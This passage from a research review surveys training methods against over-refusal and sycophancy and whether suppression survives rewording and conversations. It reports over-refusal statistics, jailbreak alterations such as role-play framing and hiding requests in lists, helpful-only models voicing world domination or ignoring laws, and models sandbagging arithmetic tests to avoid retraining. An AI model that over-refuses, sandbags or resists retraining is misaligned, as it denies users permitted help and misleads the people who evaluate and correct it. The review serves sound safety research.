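| Llama-2-13B | 0.159 | −0.081 | −0.113 |

The printed formula uses whole responses, but values this small are probably averages per token. If so, a typical token of the refusal was 1.21 times as probable as a typical token of the helpful answer in the original Gemma, and 0.92 times as probable after plain supervised fine-tuning. Correctly labelled examples account for 83% to 92% of the fall in the margin, and projection accounts for the rest.

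Refusals can rise on some tests even when the margin falls. Plain supervised fine-tuning made Gemma's margin negative, but the model's refusal rate on the harder harmless prompts in OR-Bench rose from 37.8% to 41.9%.

### How harmful examples pull harmless ones along

The correction rests on an account of why over-refusal survives even when every training label is right. Take one harmless prompt. Let g<sub>r</sub> be the gradient of the supervised loss if the target were a refusal, g<sub>h</sub> the gradient if the target is the helpful answer, and ḡ the average gradient from the harmful examples. A training step of size η on the harmful examples changes the margin m of the harmless prompt by approximately

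$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\langle g_r - g_h,\; \bar{g} \rangle$$

The margin therefore rises whenever learning to refuse harmful requests is more like learning to refuse this harmless request than learning to answer it.

Harmful examples are likely to have this effect because their gradients are so similar. In Llama-2-7B, ten directions captured 78% of the energy (the summed squared size) of the gradients from harmful prompts with refusals. The refusals' stock wording explains part of this similarity, since harmless prompts paired with the same refusals reached 57%, against 29% for harmless prompts with helpful answers. On 70% to 84% of held-out harmless prompts, the pull towards refusal inside the space spanned by those ten directions (the "refusal subspace") outweighed everything outside it. The formula predicted the actual changes in the margin only moderately well, with rank correlations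 between 0.24 and 0.37, so this similarity is probably one of several causes of over-refusal.

Projection leaves the harmful examples alone. It takes the gradient for each helpful answer to a dangerous-looking prompt and deletes the part that lies in the refusal subspace:

$$\tilde{g}_h = g_h - P g_h$$

where P picks out that part. This looks backwards, because one might expect the helpful examples to push against refusal precisely there. The justification is that a step towards the helpful answer inside the subspace often raises the refusal's probability even more. This was the case for 70% to 76% of held-out prompts. For the others, the deletion slightly favours refusal.

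The refusal rate on harmless prompts depends on which directions are deleted. On OKTest, a set of harmless prompts from a source not used in training, Llama-2-7B refused 7.7% of prompts after plain supervised fine-tuning and 6.0% with projection. Deleting ten random directions instead gave a refusal rate of 11.7%, and deleting the main directions of ordinary examples gave 21.3%.

### Did refusals of harmful requests survive?

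The full method, GOAL, adds a second term that pushes apart the model's internal states for harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. The table gives over-refusal on held-out OR-Bench prompts and on OKTest, then harmful-answer rates on JailbreakBench (100 requests) and on four other collections pooled (516 requests).

| | OR-Bench, over-refusal | OKTest, over-refusal | JailbreakBench, harmful answers | Four collections, harmful answers |
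|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-7B**, original | 37.8% | 36.0% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Supervised | 41.9% | 25.3% | 4% | 2.3% |
| GOAL | 29.9% | 12.7% | 3% | 1.2% |
| **Llama-2-7B**, original | 73.5% | 24.0% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Supervised | 34.0% | 7.7% | 4% | 2.1% |
| GOAL | 23.0% | 3.0% | 4% | 1.4% |
| **Qwen3-8B**, original | 15.6% | 4.0% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Supervised | 14.0% | 3.3% | 2% | 0.4% |
| GOAL | 13.9% | 1.0% | 2% | 0.5% |

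Over-refusal fell on both the held-out and the shifted prompts, and refusals of harmful requests mostly persisted. The one visible drawback was in Llama-2-7B, whose harmful answers across the four pooled collections rose from 1 to 11 after supervised fine-tuning and from 1 to 7 after GOAL. Qwen3-8B, the newest of these models, had much less over-refusal to remove.

Reducing over-refusal can easily make a model answer more harmful requests, as a cruder approach showed. The researchers halved the weight on the harmful examples when training Llama-2-7B. Over-refusal on OKTest fell from 7.7% to 3.3%, nearly as low as with GOAL, but the harmful-answer rate rose from 4% to 14% on JailbreakBench and from 2.1% to 12.2% on the pooled collections.

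Reducing refusals helps only if the model gives useful answers instead. Human annotators judged that Llama-2-7B refused 21.5% of 200 held-out harmless prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 10.0% after GOAL. The share of answers they rated both helpful and correct rose from 66.5% to 76.0%, so good answers replaced most of the lost refusals.

None of these runs used a likelihood penalty. DPO and ORPO also raise the probability of refusals on harmful prompts, so they could make refusals of harmless prompts more likely too, but the study did not test either method.

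### Preference pairs against over-refusal

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) used preference pairs in *EVOREFUSE*. They had GPT-4o rewrite prompts repeatedly, keeping harmless versions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused with high confidence. Many of the successful prompts relied on alarming words. The model refused to give a recipe for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor" but helped when "dangerous" was changed to "bold" and "explode" to "burst".

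The training set contained 3,000 harmless prompts, each with a helpful answer as the favoured response and a refusal as the disfavoured one. Wu and colleagues combined it with existing safety data and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using either supervised fine-tuning on the favoured responses or DPO on the pairs. The table shows refusal rates as judged by a GPT model. The first two columns cover harmful requests, so higher rates are better there, while lower rates are better in the last three. JailbreakV contains disguised harmful requests, and SGTest contains harmless requests set in Singapore.

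| | HarmBench | JailbreakV | XSTest | SGTest | EVOREFUSE test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 60% | 10% | 15% | 66% |
| Safety data only, supervised | 100% | 81% | 55% | 54% | 98% |
| With harmless prompts, supervised | 96% | 74% | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| With harmless prompts, DPO | 95% | 67% | 5% | 6% | 23% |

The harmless prompts mainly prevented the over-refusal that safety data alone would have caused. Compared with the original model, over-refusal fell modestly on XSTest and SGTest. It fell more on the last test set, but that is weaker evidence of generalisation because the same procedure produced both the test prompts and the training prompts.

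The DPO model's over-refusal rate was 2 to 3 points lower than the supervised fine-tuned model's, but its refusal rate on disguised harmful requests was also 7 points lower. Wu and colleagues call the reduction in safety modest, and the DPO model still refused more of these requests than the original model did. A developer could reasonably prefer either the DPO model or the supervised fine-tuned one.

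Matching refusal phrases would have made DPO look better at reducing over-refusal than it was. On SGTest, phrase matching gave over-refusal rates of 1% for DPO and 8% for supervised fine-tuning, while the GPT judge gave 6% and 9%. On HarmBench, phrase matching found refusals in 89% of the DPO model's answers, and the judge found them in 95%. One explanation is that the penalty reduced the stock wording of refusals faster than it reduced refusals themselves, as one would expect when every disfavoured response is a refusal in similar words.

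DPO can also reduce over-refusal when the pairs favour refusals. In the Hausa study, over-refusal fell from 40.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 11.0% after DPO, and the model still refused every harmful request. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that DPO taught the model when to refuse. However, the model's helpfulness score on harmless prompts rose only from 0.18 to 0.255 out of 1, and the share of its refusals that the judge rated low in quality rose from 68% to about 95%. The untrained model scored almost the same as the DPO model on all of these measures, including over-refusal, so DPO may have largely undone the supervised stage rather than taught the model when to refuse.

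How the refusals in the training data are written also affects how often the model refuses. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO runs in which human-written refusals, to which the model assigned low probability, inflated the refusal rate, while model-generated refusals did not. In supervised fine-tuning, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found less over-refusal when the safe responses omitted the stock refusal statement and, for example, gave only the reasons for refusing.

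Preference training can remove wanted refusals even when it doesn't target them. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a one-billion-parameter model that had learned to refuse during supervised fine-tuning and ran DPO on it with 60,000 general helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 11.7 percentage points on AdvBench, 33.0 on BeaverTails and 51.9 on the harmful half of XSTest, an average of 32.2.

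A second model was trained on 500 million tokens of safety-related text at the end of pretraining. It refused no more often than the first before DPO, but its refusal rate fell by only 24.0 points. Measuring refusals before a round of preference training therefore doesn't show how many will remain afterwards. Both models were small and had little pretraining, so refusals may fall less in a commercial model.

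### Models that comply with everything

Evaluators use helpful-only models to test for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, where an ordinary model's refusals would hide what it can do. Developers may also want them for work that an ordinary model might resist, such as training a new model with different values.

Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) examined five existing models of this kind. Three were helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The fourth, Jinx-32B, was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The fifth was a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made by abliteration, which edits the refusal direction out of a model's weights. The training methods for most of the other four are not public.

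The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did. When the user asked about a harmful answer the model had just given, Sonnet 4.5 and Jinx often expressed regret and disowned the answer as inappropriate. Khursheed and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned to comply without acquiring a consistent character that would do so.

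Most of the models kept helping with harmful requests even when a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation) asked them to be harmless and refuse such requests, although they could follow other system prompts. An evaluator therefore could not restore the safeguards just by asking for them in the system prompt.

Sycophancy was also common. Every model except Sonnet 4.5 tended to validate users who expressed delusions. Training a model never to refuse a request may also teach it not to question the user's beliefs.

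The most serious finding was broader misalignment, meaning harmful attitudes on subjects unrelated to the training. Jinx answered open-ended questions by recommending crimes, expressing a wish for world domination and citing imaginary instructions to ignore human laws. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 showed misalignment much less often, usually by expressing a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could serve users better.

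*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 7% before any further training, and that further training on some harmless data raised the score up to threefold. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward its reasoning model o3-mini for wrong information or insecure code, the resulting misalignment was strongest in a helpful-only version.

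When refusals are suppressed, slanted answers can replace them. Qwen models avoid or slant their answers on subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. In tests with reasoning switched on, Khursheed and colleagues found that the original Qwen3.5 refused 21% of such questions and gave the Party's view on 72.5%. The abliterated version refused none but gave the Party's view on 96.5%, so it would have looked completely successful if only refusals had been measured. Jinx refused 5% and gave the Party's view on 50%, while the helpful-only Opus 4.5 did neither on any question.

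### Was the anti-refusal data to blame?

To find out where these problems come from, Khursheed and colleagues trained helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They used supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, both of which rewarded compliance with harmful requests, and mixed in mathematics problems to preserve general ability.

The new models reproduced most of the faults. They very often flattered users, ignored system prompts that told them to refuse, and expressed regret when asked about their harmful answers. They also showed some broader misalignment, which generally grew as training went on. This misalignment was subtle in Haiku, which often expressed a wish for greater capabilities but only occasionally gave a highly inappropriate answer unprompted.

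Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so as a control the researchers repeated the supervised stage with the same amount of harmless data in place of the compliance examples. The resulting models rarely answered harmful requests and showed no flagrant misalignment, which suggests that the compliance data caused both behaviours. The control did not cover the reinforcement learning stage.

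Khursheed and colleagues also found that the amount of misalignment depended on which model wrote the compliance examples. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on three models' answers to the same prompts, after checking that all the answers were harmful.

The results also depended on the starting model. Base models have had no assistant training, but some learned to follow instructions from harmless mathematics transcripts alone and then often refused harmful requests. Anti-refusal training often produced more misalignment in base models than in finished assistants. Prior safety training may therefore offer some protection, even when a developer is trying to remove the refusals it produced.

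### From English to Chinese

The suppression generalised very well from English to Chinese. All the training data were in English, but the Qwen models also refused less on politically sensitive subjects when users wrote in Chinese, and in some cases they gave the Party's view less often. They also complied with most StrongREJECT prompts translated into Chinese. The simple anti-refusal data contained nothing about censorship, so the suppression also generalised to a new subject.

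A likely reason is that a model represents refusal internally in much the same way in several languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that the refusal directions for English and Belarusian affected refusals across languages in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, while those for Bashkir and Tajik had little reliable effect. Qwen models were trained on a great deal of Chinese, so transfer from English to Chinese is easier than transfer to a language with little training data.

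The suppression of refusals generalised beyond its training examples, with compliance spreading to a new language. But the same models disavowed their answers immediately afterwards, which suggests that training had not instilled the reasons for complying.

### What carries over to a likelihood penalty?

Khursheed and colleagues did not use DPO or ORPO, so their results don't show how often a likelihood penalty on refusals would produce these faults, or how DPO would affect a model's wider character. The control links the faults to the content of the responses, and a developer who used preference pairs for the same purpose would favour the same kind of response. ORPO is closer than DPO to what they tested because it includes a supervised term.

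These results are also not a reason to avoid reducing over-refusal. The compliance data contained answers to harmful requests, whereas GOAL and *EVOREFUSE* trained models to answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. Neither study tested for broader misalignment, but helpful answers to harmless questions resemble the harmless control data much more than the compliance data.

### Training on a written character

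As a remedy, Khursheed and colleagues tried teaching the model a character for whom compliance makes sense. They wrote a constitution, a document describing how a well-behaved helpful-only model thinks and acts. One version added questions and answers about the constitution to the supervised and reinforcement learning stages. A judge model rewarded answers that fitted the constitution. A second version also included synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on many generated documents based on the constitution.

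Both versions reduced broader misalignment and regret while keeping compliance with harmful requests high. The models were also better at refusing when a system prompt told them to, and the Qwen versions gave fewer censored answers. The version with documents very rarely expressed regret and usually said it had no ethical qualms.

In its reasoning, the version of Haiku without documents often cited its constitution and stated that no safety deliberation was needed. The version with documents behaved in line with the constitution but rarely mentioned it, which suggests that it had absorbed the character more fully.

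Several problems remained:

- The models still often validated delusions, even though the training had tried to prevent this.
- Without a reasoning step before the answer, they showed more misalignment and other faults than with one.
- The document-trained Haiku often described itself as an ordinary harmless assistant when asked which kind of model it was.
- Many helpful-only models ignored signs of distress. If a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something else, they often answered the question without a word of sympathy. A system prompt asking for compassion partly corrected this in the document-trained Haiku.

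Training on the documents also worsened "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. Khursheed and colleagues gave the models simple arithmetic tests along with information that a high score would lead to retraining. Models trained on the documents sandbagged much more often than ordinary models or the researchers' other helpful-only models. They did so most when the system prompt gave them a goal that retraining would threaten, but occasionally they sandbagged without one, after inventing a goal such as being deployed. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 also sandbagged more than the ordinary version when it had a goal. This is a problem in a model meant to measure dangerous capabilities, because a low score might reflect the model's choice rather than its ability.

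Training on documents is not a general protection against misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that it did not prevent the misalignment that follows when a model learns to cheat its reward. The general idea of a helpful-only character was also not enough to produce the better behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues had to write specific behaviours into the training, such as obeying a system prompt that asks for refusals and answering political questions objectively.

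## Does suppression survive rewording?

The helpful-only models in the previous section were trained in English but also complied in Chinese, so a change of wording does not necessarily undo what a model has learned. Within one language, a user can reword a request in two ways. A true paraphrase expresses the same request in different words, such as "How do I stop a Python process?" instead of "How do I kill a Python process?". An added cue leaves the request unchanged but adds context, such as the user's opinion, a claim to be a lawyer or a fictional frame.

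Unlike a paraphrase, a cue adds information that may sometimes justify a different answer. But a user's opinion about an arithmetic problem is no reason to change the answer, and a fictional setting does not make working weapon instructions safe.

Social cues in a prompt also tend to affect sycophancy more than rewording does. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that read both images and text under several kinds of social pressure, each worded in several ways. Sycophancy varied 2.1 times as much between kinds of pressure as between paraphrases of the same kind. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open-weight models the same situations with different cues. Requests for validation or expressions of distress often made the models more sycophantic, while an instruction to judge independently tended to make them less so.

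The wording of a cue can still matter. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), a claim that the user was a lawyer made models refuse more often. Paraphrasing the claim hardly changed Llama's refusals (11 and 12 out of 200) but raised those of another model, Apertus, from 34 to 57.

### How much does a paraphrase change?

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) reworded each of 370 harmful requests in four ways: an English paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They made the paraphrases by machine-translating the requests into a distant language and back. They sent identical prompts to five models from 2024 and 2025, and did the same with 250 harmless prompts from XSTest.

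The first two columns of figures compare the original wording with the English paraphrase. The last two cover all four new forms and show the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer only after rewording, and the share of harmless prompts that got a refusal only after rewording.

| | Refusals, original / paraphrase | Harmful answers, original / paraphrase | New harmful answers | New over-refusals |
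|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.2% / 87.6% | 7.6% / 7.3% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% / 88.4% | 5.4% / 7.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% / 77.8% | 15.1% / 13.2% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% / 71.6% | 14.9% / 14.3% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.3% / 78.9% | 18.9% / 13.8% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

Paraphrasing the requests changed each model's refusal rate by at most 2.4 percentage points. However, the models answered some requests they had refused in the original wording and refused others they had answered, and these changes partly cancelled out in the totals. A developer who tests only one wording of each request may therefore get the overall refusal rate about right but miss many requests that the model would answer if they were reworded.

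Random variation does not explain these changes. Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times at temperature 0. The text of the answers often changed, but no safe answer became harmful. This check matters more at higher temperatures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. The model's decision changed at least once on 32% of the prompts, even though their wording stayed the same.

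Sometimes a single word determines whether a model refuses a prompt. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) replaced one influential word with a synonym in harmless prompts that models had refused. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points, so the drop was not just a result of asking again.

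Wording also affects whether models refuse ordinary requests. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), models never refused requests for a list of local providers, but they refused 64% to 84% of the time when requests about doctors or nursing homes were framed around advice or trust. The two kinds of request are only loose paraphrases of each other, since asking whom to trust calls for a judgement that asking for a list does not.

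Models that refuse equally often can also differ in how erratically they refuse. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built about 10,000 harmless prompts in clusters of paraphrases. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 500 of them. By the researchers' measure, roughly 200 of Mistral's refusals seriously conflicted with its acceptance of similar prompts, compared with 2 of Qwen's. The measure is indirect because it scores how differently a model processes the refused and accepted prompts, rather than counting reversed decisions within a cluster.

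For sycophancy, *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) compared three phrasings of the same challenge to a model's answer. Models were only moderately consistent across the three in whether they kept their answer or gave way.

None of these studies isolates the effect of preference training. They tested finished models that had been through several kinds of training, and did not compare the same model before and after a DPO or ORPO stage. They show how much behaviour varies with wording, but not whether a likelihood penalty affects that variation.

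### Penalties and unfamiliar wording

The closest evidence on penalties alone comes from unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing particular facts. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) tested gradient ascent, which lowers the likelihood of text containing the facts, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which resembles DPO without the favoured responses. Both worked well on ordinary questions but much less well on multiple-choice questions and questions whose answers used words absent from training. For Llama 3, gradient ascent cut the probability of the answer by 42% on ordinary questions and by 15% on questions with unfamiliar answer words.

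*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) used a related penalty, SimNPO, and found that the unlearned facts were most accessible through paraphrases that changed a modal verb, such as "can" or "should". These paraphrases also ranked first before unlearning, so the result doesn't show that SimNPO missed them in particular. Unlike a habit such as refusing, a fact is tied to specific answer words, so suppression may carry over to new wording better for behaviours than for facts.

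Suppression did carry over to paraphrases with one method that doesn't use a likelihood penalty. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reduced sycophancy by pruning, which removes selected parts of a model. The sycophancy score fell from 51.3 to 29.4 on the prompt wording used to choose those parts, and by about as much on close paraphrases (50.6 to 27.9) and more natural ones (53.5 to 31.6).

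### Putting altered prompts into the training data

A more direct approach is to train on the altered prompts themselves. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, using two sizes each of Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each altered prompt contained the same request as a plain prompt plus a cue, so the study did not test true paraphrases.

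The researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench and altered them by asking the model to play a role, adding text before or after them, or hiding them in a long list of harmless requests. They kept only the cases where the model refused the original request but answered the altered one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

DPO trained the model to refuse the altered prompt as it had refused the plain one. Each training pair used the altered prompt, with the model's own refusal of the plain prompt as the preferred response and its own harmful answer to the altered prompt as the dispreferred one. The data were on-policy, and every pair contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer, which makes harmful displacement less likely according to Razin and colleagues' theory.

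Consistency training on outputs, which Irpan and colleagues call BCT, is supervised fine-tuning on the same altered prompt and favoured response that DPO uses, but with no disfavoured response to penalise. Comparing the two methods comes close to isolating the effect of the penalty, although DPO also has a reference model and each method had its own learning rate.

Consistency training on activations, or ACT, trains on prompts alone. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it reads each token. The loss is the average squared distance between those for the altered prompt and those that the original model computed for the plain prompt:

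$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\Bigl[\bigl\lVert h_{\theta,t,\ell}(\text{altered}) - h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(\text{plain}) \bigr\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

Here h is the activation at token position t and layer ℓ, θ denotes the weights being trained, and θ<sub>0</sub> denotes the original weights. The average covers only the closing tokens that the two prompts share, because training on every position was unstable.

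Before training a model this way, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from plain prompts into Gemma 2 2B as it processed altered ones. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they copied activations at a single layer, the rate was only 65%.

### Results on harmful requests

The first table gives harmful-answer rates on altered requests from ClearHarm and WildguardTest, two collections absent from training. Each cell shows ClearHarm first.

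| | Before | DPO | Consistency, outputs | Consistency, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% / 39.2% | 2.2% / 21.3% | 2.1% / 16.8% | 16.9% / 21.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% / 44.4% | 1.8% / 13.3% | 3.5% / 17.4% | 13.5% / 24.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% / 51.4% | 20.8% / 23.6% | 33.7% / 20.3% | 72.4% / 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% / 55.5% | 5.6% / 14.1% | 11.0% / 18.4% | 56.3% / 38.7% |
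| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% / 47.2% | 3.5% / 8.1% | 2.9% / 8.4% | 52.2% / 24.0% |

The second gives the share of harmless prompts that each model answered, so higher is better. Each cell shows the result on XSTest first, then the result on harmless WildJailbreak prompts worded like attempts to get past refusals.

| | Before | DPO | Consistency, outputs | Consistency, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
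| Gemma 2 2B | 69.8% / 95.2% | 64.0% / 88.6% | 67.4% / 92.2% | 69.8% / 93.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.4% / 93.3% | 73.3% / 88.5% | 72.1% / 90.5% | 75.6% / 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% / 98.1% | 86.0% / 91.4% | 86.0% / 92.4% | 89.5% / 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.0% / 97.1% | 86.0% / 76.2% | 93.0% / 89.4% | 94.2% / 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.5% / 98.1% | 83.7% / 63.8% | 77.9% / 73.1% | 81.4% / 95.2% |

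DPO greatly reduced harmful answers in every model, so suppression through a likelihood penalty can hold across changes of form when the training pairs contain such changes. The penalty probably accounts for only part of the reduction, because training on outputs used the same favoured responses without a penalty and achieved most of the same reduction. DPO had lower harmful-answer rates in both large Gemma models, but the two methods were nearly equal in Gemini, and training on outputs did better on WildguardTest in both small models.

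Irpan and colleagues also tried negative preference optimisation (NPO), which penalises unwanted responses without favouring any alternative. It did worse, and they could not get it to work well even after much tuning.

It is less certain how far the suppression generalises. The test mixed alterations used in training with new ones, and Irpan and colleagues report only the combined rates. They also didn't use DPO to train a model on unaltered prompts alone, which would have shown how much the altered prompts contributed.

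The increase in over-refusal varied a lot between models. Gemma 2 2B's score on XSTest fell from 69.8% to 64.0%, a difference of five prompts out of 86, which is well within the margin of error. For Gemini, DPO cut answers to the harmless WildJailbreak prompts from 98.1% to 63.8%, a drop far too large to be chance.

These losses probably arose because all the altered prompts in training were harmful, and the favoured response to each was a refusal. A model could meet the training objective by learning to ignore the alteration and judge the request, or by learning to refuse anything written in that style. These two rules lead to different responses on the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, and the larger losses there suggest that some models partly learned to refuse the style. Training on outputs had the same weakness. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless prompts that look harmful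 would reduce the problem, but they left these out to compare the methods on their own.

Their choice of settings also affected how many harmless prompts the models still answered. For each method, they picked the learning rate that best balanced safety and helpfulness on HarmBench and OR-Bench. In Gemini, some other settings for training on outputs improved safety less but left the model answering more harmless prompts.

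Training on activations, by contrast, caused little over-refusal but much weaker suppression in the newer models. Combining the two forms of consistency training in Gemini gave about the same results as training on outputs alone. In Gemma 3 4B, training on outputs pushed the activations for plain and altered prompts further apart, so the two methods seem to change a model in different ways.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found a similar pattern for DPO. It had the lowest harmful-answer rate in most settings, but its effect on over-refusal varied by model. Later fine-tuning on harmless data could raise the harmful-answer rate substantially, most of all under one widely known role-play prompt.

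### Results on sycophancy

In the sycophancy experiment, the altered prompt was a multiple-choice question in which the user said they preferred a wrong answer. Training used questions from three collections and the test used MMLU, so the test questions and their source were new, but the kind of cue was the same. The table shows how often each model chose the user's wrong answer.

| | Before | DPO | Consistency, outputs | Consistency, activations |
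|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% | 28.0% | 38.3% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% | 28.1% | 20.0% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9% | 33.9% | 26.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2% | 27.5% | 20.5% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% | 27.0% | 10.8% | 13.3% |

DPO was the best method for the smallest model and the worst for Gemini, where it nearly doubled the sycophancy it was meant to remove. Gemini's accuracy on unaltered questions barely changed (90.3% before and 89.6% after), so it hadn't lost its knowledge. In the other three models, DPO helped a little, and both forms of consistency training helped more.

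Model size does not explain this well, because DPO helped Gemma 3 27B slightly more than it helped Gemma 3 4B. The benefit is more closely related to how often the model agreed with users before training. The model that agreed most often gained by far the most, and the one that agreed least often got worse. With only five models, this may be a coincidence, but there is a plausible reason. When a model rarely follows the user's suggestion, its answers to the plain and altered questions will usually match. Unless the researchers filtered out such pairs, as they did for harmful requests, DPO would have penalised correct answers for small differences in wording. Pairs of similar responses are also the ones that cause displacement in Razin and colleagues' experiments. Nobody has checked whether this happened in Gemini.

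Irpan and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to train Gemini on answers that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had written to the same questions. This made Gemini somewhat more sycophantic and cut its accuracy on unaltered questions from 90.3% to 66.4%. Training on a model's own answers avoids that loss of accuracy.

### Cues that were not in the training data

Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, studied the harder case of new kinds of cue. They trained models on questions accompanied by an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them with five other cues, such as worked examples with wrong answers. Consistency training on outputs reduced the influence of the new cues on Llama 3.1 8B. It did not reduce their average influence on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, mainly because that model became more susceptible to the one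 cue that spanned several turns.

Training also had a side effect, which was that when the models did follow a cue, they mentioned it less often in their reasoning. The target responses were responses to the plain prompt, so they did not mention the cue, and the loss discouraged mentioning it as well as following it. DPO pairs built in Irpan and colleagues' way have the same kind of favoured response and might have the same effect, but Imran and colleagues did not test DPO.

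Their alternative, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning to control only how often the model gives the answer the cue suggests. Let p be that rate on the altered prompt and p<sub>ref</sub> the rate on the plain one. Each sampled response gets the reward

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

where T is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 if it does not. Suppose the rates are 40% and 5%. A response that follows the cue gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets +0.14. The reward is zero once the two rates match, and it never depends on whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

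Rate matching reduced the average influence of the new cues in both models and mostly preserved mentions of them. It needed 64 training questions, compared with at least 2,000 for training on outputs, but for each question the model had to write 128 responses to the plain prompt and 128 to the altered one.

### When the plain answer is a poor guide

All these methods assume that the model behaves well on the plain prompt. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model could otherwise learn to be consistently unsafe, so they filtered their data.

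Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in controlled ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including the two that Irpan and colleagues used. The training generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

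These models had learned sycophancy from examples in which the model confirmed a user's correct answer to a mathematics problem. They then confirmed wrong answers too. Africa and Mani argue that consistency training tends to remove faults that appear only under some conditions and to strengthen those that are stable. Fine-tuning the models on their own answers, without selecting for consistency, also produced much of the effect on the less stable faults.

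## Does suppression last through a conversation?

A model trained on single replies can still handle conversations well. In the original ORPO experiments, two Mistral models trained on single-turn pairs scored 7.23 and 7.32 out of 10 on MT-Bench, about the same as much larger models such as Llama-2-Chat 70B. MT-Bench rates a model's answers to 80 questions and one follow-up to each. It doesn't test whether an unwanted behaviour stays suppressed when the user keeps pressing for it.

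An average over both turns can also hide a decline between them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-Instruct scored 1.04 points lower on the second turn than on the first. The drop grew to 1.45 points after supervised fine-tuning and 1.48 after DPO. The paper suggests that DPO teaches a model to stick to its first answer by contrasting responses. That can't fully explain the larger drop, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't contrast responses and widened the drop almost as much.

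### What a single-turn pair leaves open

In a conversation, the model's reply at turn t depends on the whole history up to that point:

$$h_t = (u_1, a_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, u_t)$$

where u stands for the user's messages and a for the model's replies. A single-turn pair covers only the case where the history is one message. Every later history contains text that the model wrote, so two models with the same loss on the training pairs can soon be answering quite different histories. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, prove that a low preference loss on fixed pairs does not by itself put any useful limit on the number of harmful replies in a longer conversation. A limit requires further assumptions about how closely the later histories resemble the training data.

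Persistence matters even if the model never weakens. If the chance of a failure at each turn is at least p, the chance of at least one failure in T turns is at least

$$1 - (1-p)^T$$

With p at 5%, this is 23% after five turns and 72% after 25.

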